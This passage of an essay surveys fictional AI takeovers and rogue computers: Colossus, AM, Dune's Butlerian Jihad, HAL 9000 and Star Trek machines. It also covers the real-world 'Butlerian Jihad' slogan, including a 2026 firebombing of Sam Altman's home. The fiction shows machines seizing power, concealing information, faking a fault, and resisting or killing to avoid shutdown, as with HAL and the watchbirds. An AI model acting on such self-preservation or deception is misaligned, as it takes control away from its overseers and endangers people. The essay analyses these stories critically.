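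Colossus rules largely through people. It has no robots or army and can't arrest or shoot anyone itself. It gives orders, and officials obey because it would destroy a city if they refused. This makes the takeover more believable than most in the period, since the author has to give the machine only the power to destroy cities, and the government in the story has already handed that over.

### The peace that Colossus offers

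At the end of the novel, Colossus announces that it controls the world. It orders Forbin to build a still more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose residents must leave. In despair, Forbin asks it to kill him. Colossus tells him that people will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the book's last word is "Never?" In the sequels, published in 1974 and 1977, religious sects worship the machine.

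In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer argues its case at greater length. In a worldwide broadcast, it offers "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied death". It says that its makers built it to prevent war, that it has done so, and that it has killed thousands to save millions. It says it will end famine, overpopulation and disease, and tells its listeners that freedom was an illusion and that they are losing only their pride.

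It is hard to know whether to believe Colossus. It claims to be carrying out its original purpose more thoroughly than anyone intended, which would put it with the humanoids, as a machine that protects people against their will. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says instead that the computer develops ambitions of its own. Colossus's own account explains more of the plot, since a machine whose job is to prevent a nuclear war has good reason to link up with the enemy's machine and take the weapons away from both governments. But preventing war doesn't obviously require it to solve the mysteries of the universe, which it also promises to do. Its listeners can't check its motives, just as people couldn't check those of Asimov's Machines, though the Machines kept their interference small, while Colossus uses public executions and burning cities.

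The encyclopedia also finds the usual message in the film, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. Forbin would certainly agree, but nobody in the film gets to weigh the two. By the time Colossus offers its terms, people who refuse them will die, so their answer is little evidence of what they value. The only free choice came earlier, when the President decided to turn Colossus on, believing he was choosing safety without giving up any freedom.

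The encyclopedia calls Colossus a computer of the old school, emotionless and nearly all-powerful, in contrast to the "neurotic" HAL of *2001*. It looked convincing because the production used real equipment lent by the computer manufacturer Control Data Corporation, according to TCM's *Colossus*. Some references date the film to 1969, but TCM's *The Forbin Project* puts its New York opening on 4 May 1970. It failed at the box office and found its following later, so it can't have done much to create the public's fear of computers, which surveys had already recorded in 1963.

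### AM, and what hatred changes

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (*If*, March 1967), three war computers belonging to rival powers also join forces, and together they call themselves AM. AM kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive inside itself to torture. When the story opens, it has been torturing them for 109 years.

h2g2's *Computers In Science Fiction* attributes the revolt to indignation at the flaws people had built into the machines. Ellison's narrator, Ted, gives a sadder reason. People gave AM a mind by accident and gave it nothing to do except fight a war. It can think, but it can't go anywhere or belong anywhere, and killing the human race hasn't changed that. Its hatred has a cause, then, as the hatred of Čapek's robots did. But those robots had work to go back to after they won. AM has none, and it would lose its only occupation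 if its prisoners died.

Ellison's story is much vaguer about how a computer built for war gained the power to make people immortal and reshape their bodies. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it a surreal extravaganza, which seems fair. *Colossus* gives a more plausible account of how people might lose control of their weapons. Ellison adds a machine that pays close attention to human beings and knows exactly what hurts them. Asimov's Herbie had the same knowledge but used it to spare people's feelings.

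These motives matter most after people have lost control, because they determine what anyone can still do. People can't bargain with a claw or a berserker, because they have nothing to offer that would make it stop. In Saberhagen's stories, humans called "goodlife" serve the berserkers in return for staying alive, but the order to destroy life covers them too, so serving only delays their deaths. A machine that wants to survive, like Vulcan 3, might leave people alone if it stopped seeing them as a threat, though that would be hard to achieve during a revolt. Colossus does bargain, and it keeps its word as far as anyone can tell, so people who obey it can expect to live and perhaps to live well.

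AM's prisoners can defeat it only by dying. Ted and Ellen kill the other three with spears of ice, and Ted then kills Ellen before AM can intervene. A berserker would have counted the four deaths as a success, but they infuriate AM, which turns Ted into a soft, slug-like creature that has no mouth and can't harm itself.

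## Dune and its ban on thinking machines, 1963 to 2026

Frank Herbert's *Dune* is set some ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a religious war in which people destroyed the computers. Law and scripture have forbidden new ones ever since. Paul Atreides, a duke's son, moves with his family to the desert planet Arrakis, loses his father to a rival house, the Harkonnens, and takes the imperial throne at the end of the book.

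John W. Campbell, Asimov's editor, also published *Dune*. His magazine, by then renamed *Analog*, began serializing it as "Dune World" in December 1963 and ran the second half in 1965, the year the book appeared. The novel mentions the Jihad in only a few sentences, spread across a conversation, an appendix and a glossary, and readers have disagreed about the Jihad's purpose ever since.

### What the 1965 novel says

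Before this conversation, Gaius Helen Mohiam tests whether Paul is human. She is a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women with highly trained minds and bodies. She makes him keep his hand in a box that causes terrible pain, while she holds a poisoned needle to his neck. An animal would pull its hand away. *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024) quotes her telling him afterwards that men once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to be free, "but that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

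Her remark combines two of the failures in this history. In her account, people came to depend on the machines, and the machines' owners used that dependence to rule them, which could happen even if the machines wanted nothing.

Paul replies with a commandment from the Orange Catholic Bible, the main scripture of his time: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." Mohiam thinks the wording should have been "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind." Herbert's glossary has a third version, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind," which is the one people usually quote today.

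The wording could matter a good deal. A counterfeit passes for the real thing, so Mohiam's version might allow a machine that does sums and that nobody would mistake for a person. "Likeness" is vaguer and can cover anything that does part of a mind's work. Herbert's characters apply the ban broadly. Blank points out in *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI* that they don't even have pocket calculators.

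In the glossary, which Blank also reproduces, Herbert defines the Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It lasted 93 years, from 201 B.G. to 108 B.G. ("before Guild", after the body that later monopolized space travel). In the appendix on religion, Herbert calls it "two generations of chaos", in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and adopted the principle "Man may not be replaced."

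In these passages, Herbert lists what the crusaders destroyed and what they believed, and Mohiam blames the machines' owners. Herbert doesn't say what the machines did, describe a battle or name a machine.

### People in place of computers

Mohiam thinks the revolt did people good. She tells Paul that it "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop, because people had to found schools to train the abilities they had lost. Two of those schools survive as great powers. The Spacing Guild specializes in mathematics and moves ships between the stars. The Bene Gesserit specialize in politics and run a secret breeding programme. Noble houses also employ Mentats, people trained to do a computer's work by taking in masses of facts and calculating the likely outcomes.

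All this depends on the spice melange, a drug that comes only from Arrakis. The Guild's navigators need it to foresee a safe course, and the Bene Gesserit use it to extend their powers. *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* describes spice as the basis of the empire's economy and the main source of its conflicts. The society that went to war to end its dependence on machines now depends on spice. Paul wins the throne by threatening to destroy the supply, and the Guild gives in because it can't operate without spice.

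The human computers, called Mentats, are also as easy to mislead as mechanical ones. Thufir Hawat, the Atreides' excellent Mentat, knows there is a traitor in the household, but the Harkonnens feed him evidence against Paul's mother, Jessica, and he wrongly concludes that she is the traitor. Asimov's robot Speedy had the same trouble on Mercury, where he was in good working order but lacked the one fact that mattered.

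The real traitor is the family doctor, Yueh. His medical school has given him Imperial Conditioning, which is supposed to make it impossible for him to take a human life, and everyone trusts it so completely that Hawat rules him out. The conditioning resembles Asimov's First Law, installed in a man and trusted for the same reason. Herbert has it fail in one of the simplest ways in this history, when the Harkonnens find out that Yueh loves his wife and take her.

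The sequels show further drawbacks of the ban. In *Dune Messiah* (1969), the old distrust of computers has spread to Mentats, so people despise the human beings who replaced the machines. *Dune notes*, a collection of quotations and commentary on the website Gwern.net, includes a portrait of an official from one of the later books. He has Mentats and enormous filing systems to serve him, and he says the right things about the Jihad, but he prefers "statistics to individuals". He behaves like a computer without having one, so if the crusaders wanted to end that way of treating people, they failed.

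### What the Jihad was fought over

*Dune notes* makes the fullest case that the Jihad was never a robot uprising. Its best evidence comes from *Children of Dune* (1976), where Paul's son Leto, who has inherited his ancestors' memories, relives the start of the Jihad. He hears a preacher in a wooden hall tell the congregation that "humans must set their own guidelines" and that they are getting rid of "the things which destroy us as humans". *Dune notes* finds this an odd speech for people whom machines are trying to exterminate, and compares it to rallying survivors in a zombie film by complaining that zombies cannot set their guidelines for them.

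In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto, who has ruled for thousands of years, explains the Jihad directly. He says its target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines", and that people had set the machines to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood they needed to make living judgments. Leto remembers the war through his ancestors, which makes him the nearest thing the books have to an eyewitness, but he also has an interest in the matter as a tyrant explaining to his subjects what is good for them.

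McBryde (2026) goes further in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, arguing that the Jihad was a war on technocracy and never on the tools. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* describes an upper class of technocrats who came to run every part of society. Mohiam's "other men with machines" supports both readings, but Herbert's glossary describes a crusade against computers, and Leto's "as much as" means the machines were a target too. The technocrats are mostly inference, since Herbert says that some men enslaved others but not who the enslavers were or how they governed.

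Some of the detailed arguments in *Dune notes* are also weaker than they look. One takes a sentence to mean that an artificial intelligence once "guided" people, which would be a strange word for extermination. But the passage is about a fencing machine, and the sentence more naturally means that computers used to guide such machines. Another relies on Paul's sister Alia, who shares Leto's ancestral memories and longs for an obedient machine adviser because "you could never distrust a machine". *Dune notes* concludes that no machine can have tried to wipe out humanity, or she would know better. By that point in *Children of Dune*, though, a dead ancestor's personality is taking over Alia's mind, and her judgement about whom to trust is terrible.

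The case that the machines were a deadlier threat starts with the words "conscious robots" in the glossary. A conscious robot might have purposes of its own, and Herbert lists conscious robots separately from computers. But the entry establishes only that such robots existed and that the crusaders destroyed them. A movement whose slogan was "Man may not be replaced" would have destroyed them even if they had done no harm.

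*God Emperor of Dune* shows killer machines in a vision of a possible future, which Leto says his long tyranny is meant to prevent. Siona, a descendant of his twin sister, sees people cowering in burrows as the machines seeking them come nearer and louder. The air smells of blood, and there is no escape. *Dune notes* compares these machines to Saberhagen's berserkers and connects them with the Ixians, engineers on the edge of the law who are trying to build weapons that guide themselves and adapt. A reader who half remembers the scene could easily mistakenly place it ten thousand years in the past.

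The passages suggest that the revolt was against dependence on machines and against the people who profited from it. They don't rule out machines that killed, and The Intrinsic Perspective's *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* is right that *Dune* leaves it unclear how literal the enslavement was. Mohiam's sentence does make it fairly clear that the enslavers were other people who had machines.

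She may not be a reliable historian either. McBryde notes that her order sits near the top of the rigid feudal society that formed after the Jihad, and that she says all this while testing whether a boy counts as human. Herbert last addresses the subject in *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), where Odrade, another Reverend Mother, senses the force that had driven the Jihad and calls it "mob motivation". Paul's own jihad has killed sixty-one billion people by *Dune Messiah*, so it would be strange to read these novels as recommending a jihad.

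### How later writers supplied a villain

Willis McNelly, a professor of English in California, edited *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), whose contributors write as if they were scholars in Herbert's universe. They give the Jihad a founder, Jehanne Butler. A hospital aborts her unborn daughter, supposedly for medical reasons, but Jehanne knows the child was healthy. She learns that the computer running the hospital has been ordering unjustified abortions as a policy.

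This fits Herbert's hints quite well. People have let a machine make a human judgement, and they discover how it has been judging only when somebody checks. Forster's Machine had also decided which infants should live. Herbert wrote a friendly foreword to the encyclopedia but reserved the right to depart from it. *Dune notes* quotes a later statement by McNelly that he and Herbert had planned to write a prequel along these lines and that Herbert had agreed to the outline. Herbert died in 1986 before they could finish it, and McNelly had nothing from him in writing.

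Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson published a different version in *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003) and *The Battle of Corrin* (2004). In these novels, a computer network called Omnius rules many planets and keeps human slaves. Erasmus, a robot who experiments on people, kills the small son of a captive, Serena Butler, and her grief starts the war. The prequels partly keep the idea in Mohiam's remark. A group of ambitious humans, the Titans, had first used machines to conquer the old empire, and Omnius took over because one Titan left too much work to his computers.

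That earlier conquest is backstory, though, and the war itself is a fight for survival against a machine tyrant. The change makes the ban much easier to defend, because readers need no theory of human dignity to see why people would outlaw machines that had enslaved and slaughtered them. In Herbert's version, a civilization gives up enormously useful tools because of what it was becoming, and a reasonable person could think that was a mistake.

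How much of this came from Frank Herbert is uncertain. In an interview that *Dune notes* reproduces, Brian Herbert describes finding notes for a seventh Dune novel in a safe-deposit box, and Anderson says they used boxes of other notes for an earlier set of prequels. Neither mentions notes about the Jihad in the interview. The commentary also points out a mismatch between *Chapterhouse: Dune*, where two mysterious figures appear to be advanced shape-changers, and the sequels, which reveal them as Omnius and Erasmus.

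Writers have since mixed the prequels' version of the Jihad with Herbert's. The Mary Sue quotes Mohiam's line about "other men with machines" and then explains the Jihad as a war against oppressive thinking machines and "their cyborg rulers", who are the Titans of the prequels. An essay in the magazine Plough opens by saying that Herbert foresaw machines trying to "eat us all". He imagined something like that in Siona's vision, but not in the passages about the Jihad.

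### The debt to Samuel Butler

Blank calls the name of the Jihad an allusion to Samuel Butler, and Plough calls it a nod to *Erewhon*. They are very probably right, since the name and the plot are unlikely to both match by chance. In *Erewhon*, a famous book, the people fought a civil war over machines and then banned them for centuries, and Herbert called a war with the same outcome "Butlerian".

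The case is still circumstantial, because it rests on the name and the likeness. A letter or interview in which Herbert named Butler as his source would settle it. Some likenesses are plainly accidents, such as the Jihad's length of 93 years, which is also the interval between *Erewhon* and *Dune*. Both the encyclopedia and the prequels explain the name within the story by inventing a woman called Butler, but this doesn't show why Herbert chose it.

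Readers can also overstate the similarity between the two books. Plough attributes to *Erewhon* a passage about people "creating our own successors" that comes from Butler's letter of 1863. Butler's treatise warns that machines will gradually become the masters, whereas Mohiam warns about other people who own machines. Ownership comes up in *Erewhon* mainly as a joke about bankers and special trains. Herbert made it the main objection, so if he took the idea of a purge from Butler, he changed the reason for it.

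### Herbert's other machines

While *Dune* was coming out as a book, Herbert published a second novel about machine minds, with almost the opposite premise. *Destination: Void* (1966), first printed in *Galaxy* in 1965 as "Do I Wake or Dream?", follows the crew of a starship carrying thousands of passengers in hibernation. Three disembodied human brains run the ship. All three break down, and because the crew can't manage the ship by hand for long, they have to build a conscious machine or die.

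Their superiors planned the emergency. An earlier attempt to create an artificial consciousness on Earth ended in slaughter, and the island where it took place disappeared. The planners therefore send crews into space to try again under pressure, where a failure will kill only the people on board. The crew's chaplain-psychiatrist, Raja Flattery, knows this and has orders to destroy the ship if the new mind looks dangerous.

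These precautions are better than most in the period. Unlike the engineers in Brown's "Answer", Herbert's planners test their machine far from Earth and put a man with a destruct switch beside it. But the test can protect Earth only from a machine that stays within the limits they imagined. Once conscious, the machine can do far more than run a ship. It brings the crew to a world where they can live and tells them to decide how they will worship it.

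So Herbert could write about a machine with its own goals when he wanted to. The absence of such a machine from the Jihad passages therefore looks more like a choice.

Herbert scorned the idea outside fiction. In 1980 he and Max Barnard published *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers, and *Dune notes* quotes several passages from it. Herbert calls talk of computer intelligence defeating human intelligence a "scare story" and probably the biggest barrier to the useful spread of personal computers. He says it makes good drama, "but it ain't gonna happen." He thinks "electronic brains" is the most misleading name anyone has given computers. He blames how people use their tools and "the beliefs we invest in them", and he wants readers to question the power structures that have grown up around limited systems.

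This is close to what Mohiam and Leto say, and it is the best evidence from outside the novels that Herbert meant the Jihad as a story about people. The evidence is limited, because he was writing a guide for nervous buyers of home computers, which gave him a good reason to call computers harmless, and he was describing the small machines of 1980. A year later he published Siona's vision of machines hunting the last human beings. He may have considered it the kind of drama he had just dismissed, or he may have worried about self-guided weapons but not about desktop computers. Those two views are compatible, since a weapon doesn't need to outthink people to hunt them.

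### "Butlerian Jihad" as a political slogan

People now use the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" in arguments about real AI, for quite different proposals. The Intrinsic Perspective calls for a ban on AI research like the existing taboo on human-animal hybrids. Settecase wrote in July 2024 that a Butlerian Jihad is needed now or will be soon, but he mainly means that people should shun generative AI. CounterVortex (2026), in the podcast *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, uses the name for the protests against AI that were spreading that September, and calls both Butler and Herbert prophets. The podcast also criticizes other opponents of AI for "counter-productive adventurism".

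The slogan has opponents too. *Against the Butlerian Jihad*, published in The Blaze after some readers took its author for a supporter, objects to any real-life version, including air strikes on data centres. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, says that people who predict an AI catastrophe borrowed their script from Herbert, and recommends Asimov's story of patience through a long crisis instead. Herbert would be an odd source for these predictions, because they usually involve human extinction by an AI with its own goals, which is much closer to the prequels than to anything Mohiam says.

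Mohiam's line about other men with machines has also circulated on social media. It suits the present argument well because a few companies own the most capable systems. The Mary Sue describes a man who, apparently to annoy people, replied to a post containing the quotation by asking Grok, X's chatbot, to explain it.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which deals with AI. McBryde reports that users of Instagram and X spent the following week joking that the Pope had finally declared the Butlerian Jihad. The joke was still circulating on 2 October, when a humour site for programmers posted a meme called *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (2026). It works because Herbert's ban is a commandment from a bible, and a pope is the obvious person to issue one. McBryde thinks the joke does harm because people who know only the commandment mistake the Jihad for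 a simple crusade against technology, and some may take it as permission for violence.

He had in mind an attack in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set an outside gate on fire and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. The criminal complaint describes a document found on him that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). The groups PauseAI and Stop AI, whose public chat servers he had joined, disowned the attack.

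The Guardian's *How a Fiery Attack on Sam Altman's Home Unfolded* (2026) reports that the attacker went by "Butlerian Jihadist" online. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) attributes this detail to the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Longview Investigations, whose journalists had come across him on Stop AI's server months earlier, gives his name there as "Butlerian Jihad".

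San Francisco prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026), and he faces separate federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. As of 8 July 2026, the state case was awaiting a preliminary hearing set for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

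Moreno-Gama's username is weak evidence that *Dune* motivated him. Longview Investigations interviewed him in January 2026, before the attack, and asked how he had come to fear AI. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, who all warn in public about advanced AI, and said he had found their arguments convincing and the replies to them poor. The interviewer mentions Herbert only to explain the username, adding that Moreno-Gama was "apparently" a fan.

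## HAL 9000 and the rogue computers of film and television, 1965 to 1969

*Dune* first appeared in a magazine, like most American stories about machine minds, and even a leading science fiction magazine of the 1960s sold only about a hundred thousand copies an issue. Film and television reached far more people. In the summer of 1966, roughly five million viewers watched each episode of "The War Machines", a *Doctor Who* serial in which a computer in London tries to take over the world. *Star Trek* had disappointing ratings for an American network series, but millions of households still watched it each week.

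*2001: A Space Odyssey* was a commercial success despite having no dialogue in its first 25 minutes. Krämer (2009) reports in *‘Dear Mr. Kubrick’* that only *Funny Girl* earned more in the United States among films released in 1968, and that by 1972 *2001* was one of the twenty highest-grossing films ever shown there. He had initially accepted the usual account, that audiences disliked the film until young people began watching it on drugs. He changed his mind after reading letters to the director, Stanley Kubrick. The studio had advertised the film as a family outing, and the letter writers included parents, clergymen and children who had gone with their school classes. One mother saw it at a drive-in, on a double bill with Winnie the Pooh. People who write letters aren't a representative sample of an audience, but many of these are unlikely to have read the science fiction magazine *Astounding*.

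### From a false alarm to four deaths

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL tells a television interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error".

The trouble begins when HAL asks Bowman whether anything about the mission strikes him as odd, and mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on its psychology report about the crew. HAL agrees, then breaks off to announce that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointing at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

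Bowman goes outside to fetch the unit, and tests find nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control then reports that results from an identical computer on Earth indicate HAL has made a mistake, and HAL blames the discrepancy on human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, one of the ship's small spacecraft, where HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

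When Poole goes out to replace the unit, HAL turns his pod against him and cuts off his air. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping men. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one at a time, while HAL says it is afraid and sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly. When HAL stops, a recorded briefing plays. An alien object buried on the Moon has sent a signal toward Jupiter, and HAL was the only one on board who knew.

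### What the film leaves open

Kubrick never shows why HAL reported a fault. It might have made an honest mistake, or invented the fault to cut the crew off from Earth. HAL's questions to Bowman may be routine, or HAL may be hoping that Bowman will guess the secret so that it no longer has to hide it. The briefing reveals that HAL was hiding something, but by then HAL is silent, and Bowman never connects the secret to HAL's behavior. The actor Douglas Rain's even voice reveals little about HAL's motives. According to ACMI's *I'm sorry, Dave. I’m afraid I can’t do that*, Rain recorded the part in a day and a half and never saw the whole script.

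Kubrick introduced much of this obscurity late. He had developed the story with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *2001* says that the script drafts included narration by Clarke throughout. Kubrick removed all of it in the last three weeks before the press screening. Clarke's novel, which explains what happened to HAL, didn't appear until about three months after the film. The Register's *2001* (2018) describes an early script in which a second, benevolent HAL was determined to thwart its evil twin, which would have made the story a contest between two machines rather than the breakdown of one.

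### Clarke's explanation

In the novel, the planners tell HAL and the three hibernating astronauts about the alien object but keep it from Bowman and Poole, who will be on television during the first weeks of the flight and might reveal the secret. HAL therefore has to hide the truth from two men it works with every day, although its makers built it to report accurately and it cannot set that aim aside. Clarke writes that "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" was slowly destroying HAL.

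HAL begins to make mistakes that it can't admit to. It reports a fault in the link to Earth, which Mission Control also uses to check HAL's performance. Mission Control diagnoses a conflict in HAL's programming and is telling the crew to disconnect HAL when the antenna fails in mid-sentence. HAL has never slept and doesn't know that it could wake again, so disconnection seems like death to it. It kills Poole with a pod. When Bowman starts to revive the hibernating crew, HAL opens the airlock doors and lets out the ship's air. It intends to finish the mission alone, as its emergency orders require.

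Clarke leaves some room for doubt. HAL's chief programmer thinks unconscious guilt made it try to break contact with Earth. Bowman likes to think that HAL never intended to kill Poole, only to destroy the evidence that its report was false, and that it panicked afterwards. The narrator adds that nobody will ever be sure, though one of the identical computers on Earth has since broken down in the same way. Clarke's 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, gives a more definite explanation. According to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*, HAL's designer finds that its basic purpose, to process information "without distortion or concealment", contradicted an order to keep the discovery secret.

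In Clarke's story, HAL wants to finish the job people gave it, but breaks down because they gave it two orders that it can't carry out together. This is a case of corruption. People often say that HAL rebelled, as BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018) does, but the word fits badly because HAL doesn't want to rule anyone. Simple measures would have prevented the breakdown. The planners could have told Bowman and Poole the truth, or let HAL say that there were subjects it wasn't free to discuss. Neither would have stopped the robot dictator of Harl Vincent's "Rex", which had goals of its own.

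The conflict explains the false alarm better than it explains the killings. Many people keep secrets from their colleagues, and some make mistakes under the strain, but very few kill anyone. To explain the murders, Clarke has to add a fear of disconnection, which was not part of HAL's orders.

*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), first published in the 1990s, considers how a lawyer might defend HAL. HAL could be less responsible if it had broken down, as an insane person is, or if it believed it was about to die. Dennett argues that Bowman commits assault rather than murder when he disconnects HAL, because he removes its memory without destroying it. If HAL didn't know it could recover, its trainers may be to blame for not telling it. In the novel, however, Mission Control has already described the disconnection as temporary, in a message HAL could hear. The three sleeping crew members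 who die in the film have no part in the plan to disconnect HAL and couldn't carry it out, so self-defence is also a poor excuse for their deaths.

Dennett calls HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story. A program that relies on rules of thumb takes risks to save time, so it must sometimes be wrong, and he quotes Alan Turing, who had said in the 1940s that an infallible machine can't also be intelligent. Dennett is right about computers, but the planners in the story don't rely entirely on HAL's boast. They keep identical computers on Earth, which catch the mistake. The crew still have no safe way to act on what they have learned, because HAL controls the pods, the doors and the life support.

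### Kubrick's advisers and IBM

Kubrick took advice from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky recalls that Kubrick came to ask him about computer graphics but eventually decided that artists could draw the ship's displays better by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to have good voices but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. HAL speaks well and plainly understands what it says, which is well beyond what Minsky expected.

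Stork, who edited a book about HAL, says that Kubrick asked Minsky innumerable questions. Minsky gives a more modest account of his influence in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, where he says that he knew little about HAL except that there would be an intelligent machine, and that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot. He had a clearer effect on the props. In *I created part of 2001*, he recalls sketching the pods' mechanical hands on the back of an envelope. HAL uses a pod with those hands to kill Poole.

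I. J. Good's contribution is harder to establish. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, and in 1965 he published a paper on "ultraintelligent" machines. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says that he went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick on science. But Kubrick made the film in England and shot most of the scenes with actors in 1966, so advice given the following year could hardly have changed HAL's part. A Virginia Tech library post says only that he was a consultant before he moved to the United States in July 1967, and that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, supposes that he "must have seemed the obvious man" to consult. None of the three sources reports anything he told Kubrick.

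IBM's part is much better documented because Kubrick wrote memos. In May 1965 he told the studio that he had hired Roger Caras to get help from large companies in exchange for publicity, an arrangement he called "cross plugging", according to Mental Floss' *Stanley Kubrick's Letters*. That September he asked Caras whether IBM could lend him someone from England to advise on dialogue and jargon. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces the request, in which he asked for a person with an eye on the future and not a "stick-in-the-mud".

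By August 1966 Kubrick was worried that IBM might feel swindled, and he asked Caras whether the company knew that "one of the main themes of the story is a psychotic computer". According to Gizmodo's summary of the reply, IBM had no objection as long as it was listed among other consultants and nobody associated it with the equipment failure. IBM's logo still appears on a cockpit panel in the film, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Stanley Kubrick Was Worried 2001*.

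Each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM in the alphabet, and many people have taken this for a joke at the company's expense. Clarke denied it and said the name stood for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". Slate's *Is HAL from 2001* (2013) notes that some people don't believe him, partly because he had watched an IBM machine sing "Daisy Bell" and then gave HAL the same song. Clarke certainly borrowed the song, but that isn't evidence about the name. Kubrick's anxious memo also makes a deliberate insult less likely.

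### Other computers on screen

HAL had several predecessors on screen, most with simpler flaws. In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), a secret agent visits a city ruled by the computer Alpha 60, which permits only logical behaviour. The authorities execute a man for having wept when his wife died, and words such as "conscience" keep disappearing from the dictionary. Alpha 60 treats whatever it can't calculate as an error to remove. Like Williamson's humanoids, it regards unhappiness as a defect, but it wants order and doesn't try to make people happy.

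WOTAN, the computer in "The War Machines", occupies London's new Post Office Tower, and engineers are about to connect it to other computers around the world. It decides that the human race is holding back progress, so it hypnotizes people, some of them over the telephone, and has them build armed machines. Nobody gave it this aim, and the script gives little reason for it, so WOTAN resembles the metal brains of the 1920s pulps. The Doctor captures one of its machines and sends it back to destroy WOTAN.

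*Star Trek* offered three rogue computers in just over a year, each with a different fault:

- Landru, in "The Return of the Archons" (February 1967), keeps a planet peaceful by controlling its people's minds, thousands of years after the death of the leader who programmed it.
- Nomad, in "The Changeling" (September 1967), is a damaged space probe from Earth that has merged with an alien probe built to sterilize soil samples. Its scrambled orders now tell it to destroy anything imperfect, and it has wiped out a solar system's inhabitants.
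- M-5, in "The Ultimate Computer" (March 1968), takes charge of the starship Enterprise for a trial and responds to a war game as if it were a real attack, killing everyone aboard another ship. Its inventor had copied patterns from his own troubled mind into it.

Of these, Nomad is the most like HAL, because two sets of orders, each harmless by itself, have combined into a murderous one. M-5 comes closest to the worry HAL's audience might have had about losing their own jobs, because its trial is meant to show that the ship can do without most of its crew, including the captain.

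### Arguing a computer to death

Captain Kirk defeats all three computers by talking to them. Nomad thinks Kirk is its creator, a scientist called Jackson Roykirk. Kirk tells it that Roykirk is dead, so it has made an error and failed to notice. Nomad's rule is to destroy whatever is in error, so it destroys itself. Kirk persuades Landru that it is harming the people it was supposed to look after, and that a society without freedom can't create anything. He gets M-5 to agree that it has committed murder and that the penalty is death. In *Alphaville*, Alpha 60 begins to fail after the secret agent sets it a riddle about something that never changes.

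Earlier stories had also used logical problems to disable machines. Asimov's Susan Calvin broke the robot Herbie with a dilemma in 1941, and Gordon R. Dickson used a paradox in "The Monkey Wrench" (*Astounding*, 1951), where a lawyer bets that he can disable an infallible computer at a remote weather station. He orders it to reject the statement he is making, because all his statements are incorrect. He wins the bet but learns afterward that he has also disabled the station's heating, which the computer controls.

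Dickson's lawyer uses a version of the liar paradox. If "this statement is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. A machine that has to label every sentence true or false will never finish labeling this one. Real programs can get caught in endless loops too, but a programmer can set a time limit or allow the answer "undecided", and an operator can restart the machine. Writers who used the paradox imagined a computer with enormous powers of reasoning that could not drop a question the way people routinely do.

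Kirk defeats Nomad without a paradox. He takes Nomad's own rule, adds a fact Nomad didn't have, and draws the correct conclusion. Nomad could escape by making an exception for itself, as a human fanatic probably would. The episode therefore rests on the rather comforting assumption that a machine strict enough to kill billions for a principle will apply it to itself when somebody points out that it should. The watchbirds in Sheckley's 1953 story also applied their rule to themselves, but their rule was against killing, so they concluded that nobody could be allowed to switch them off.

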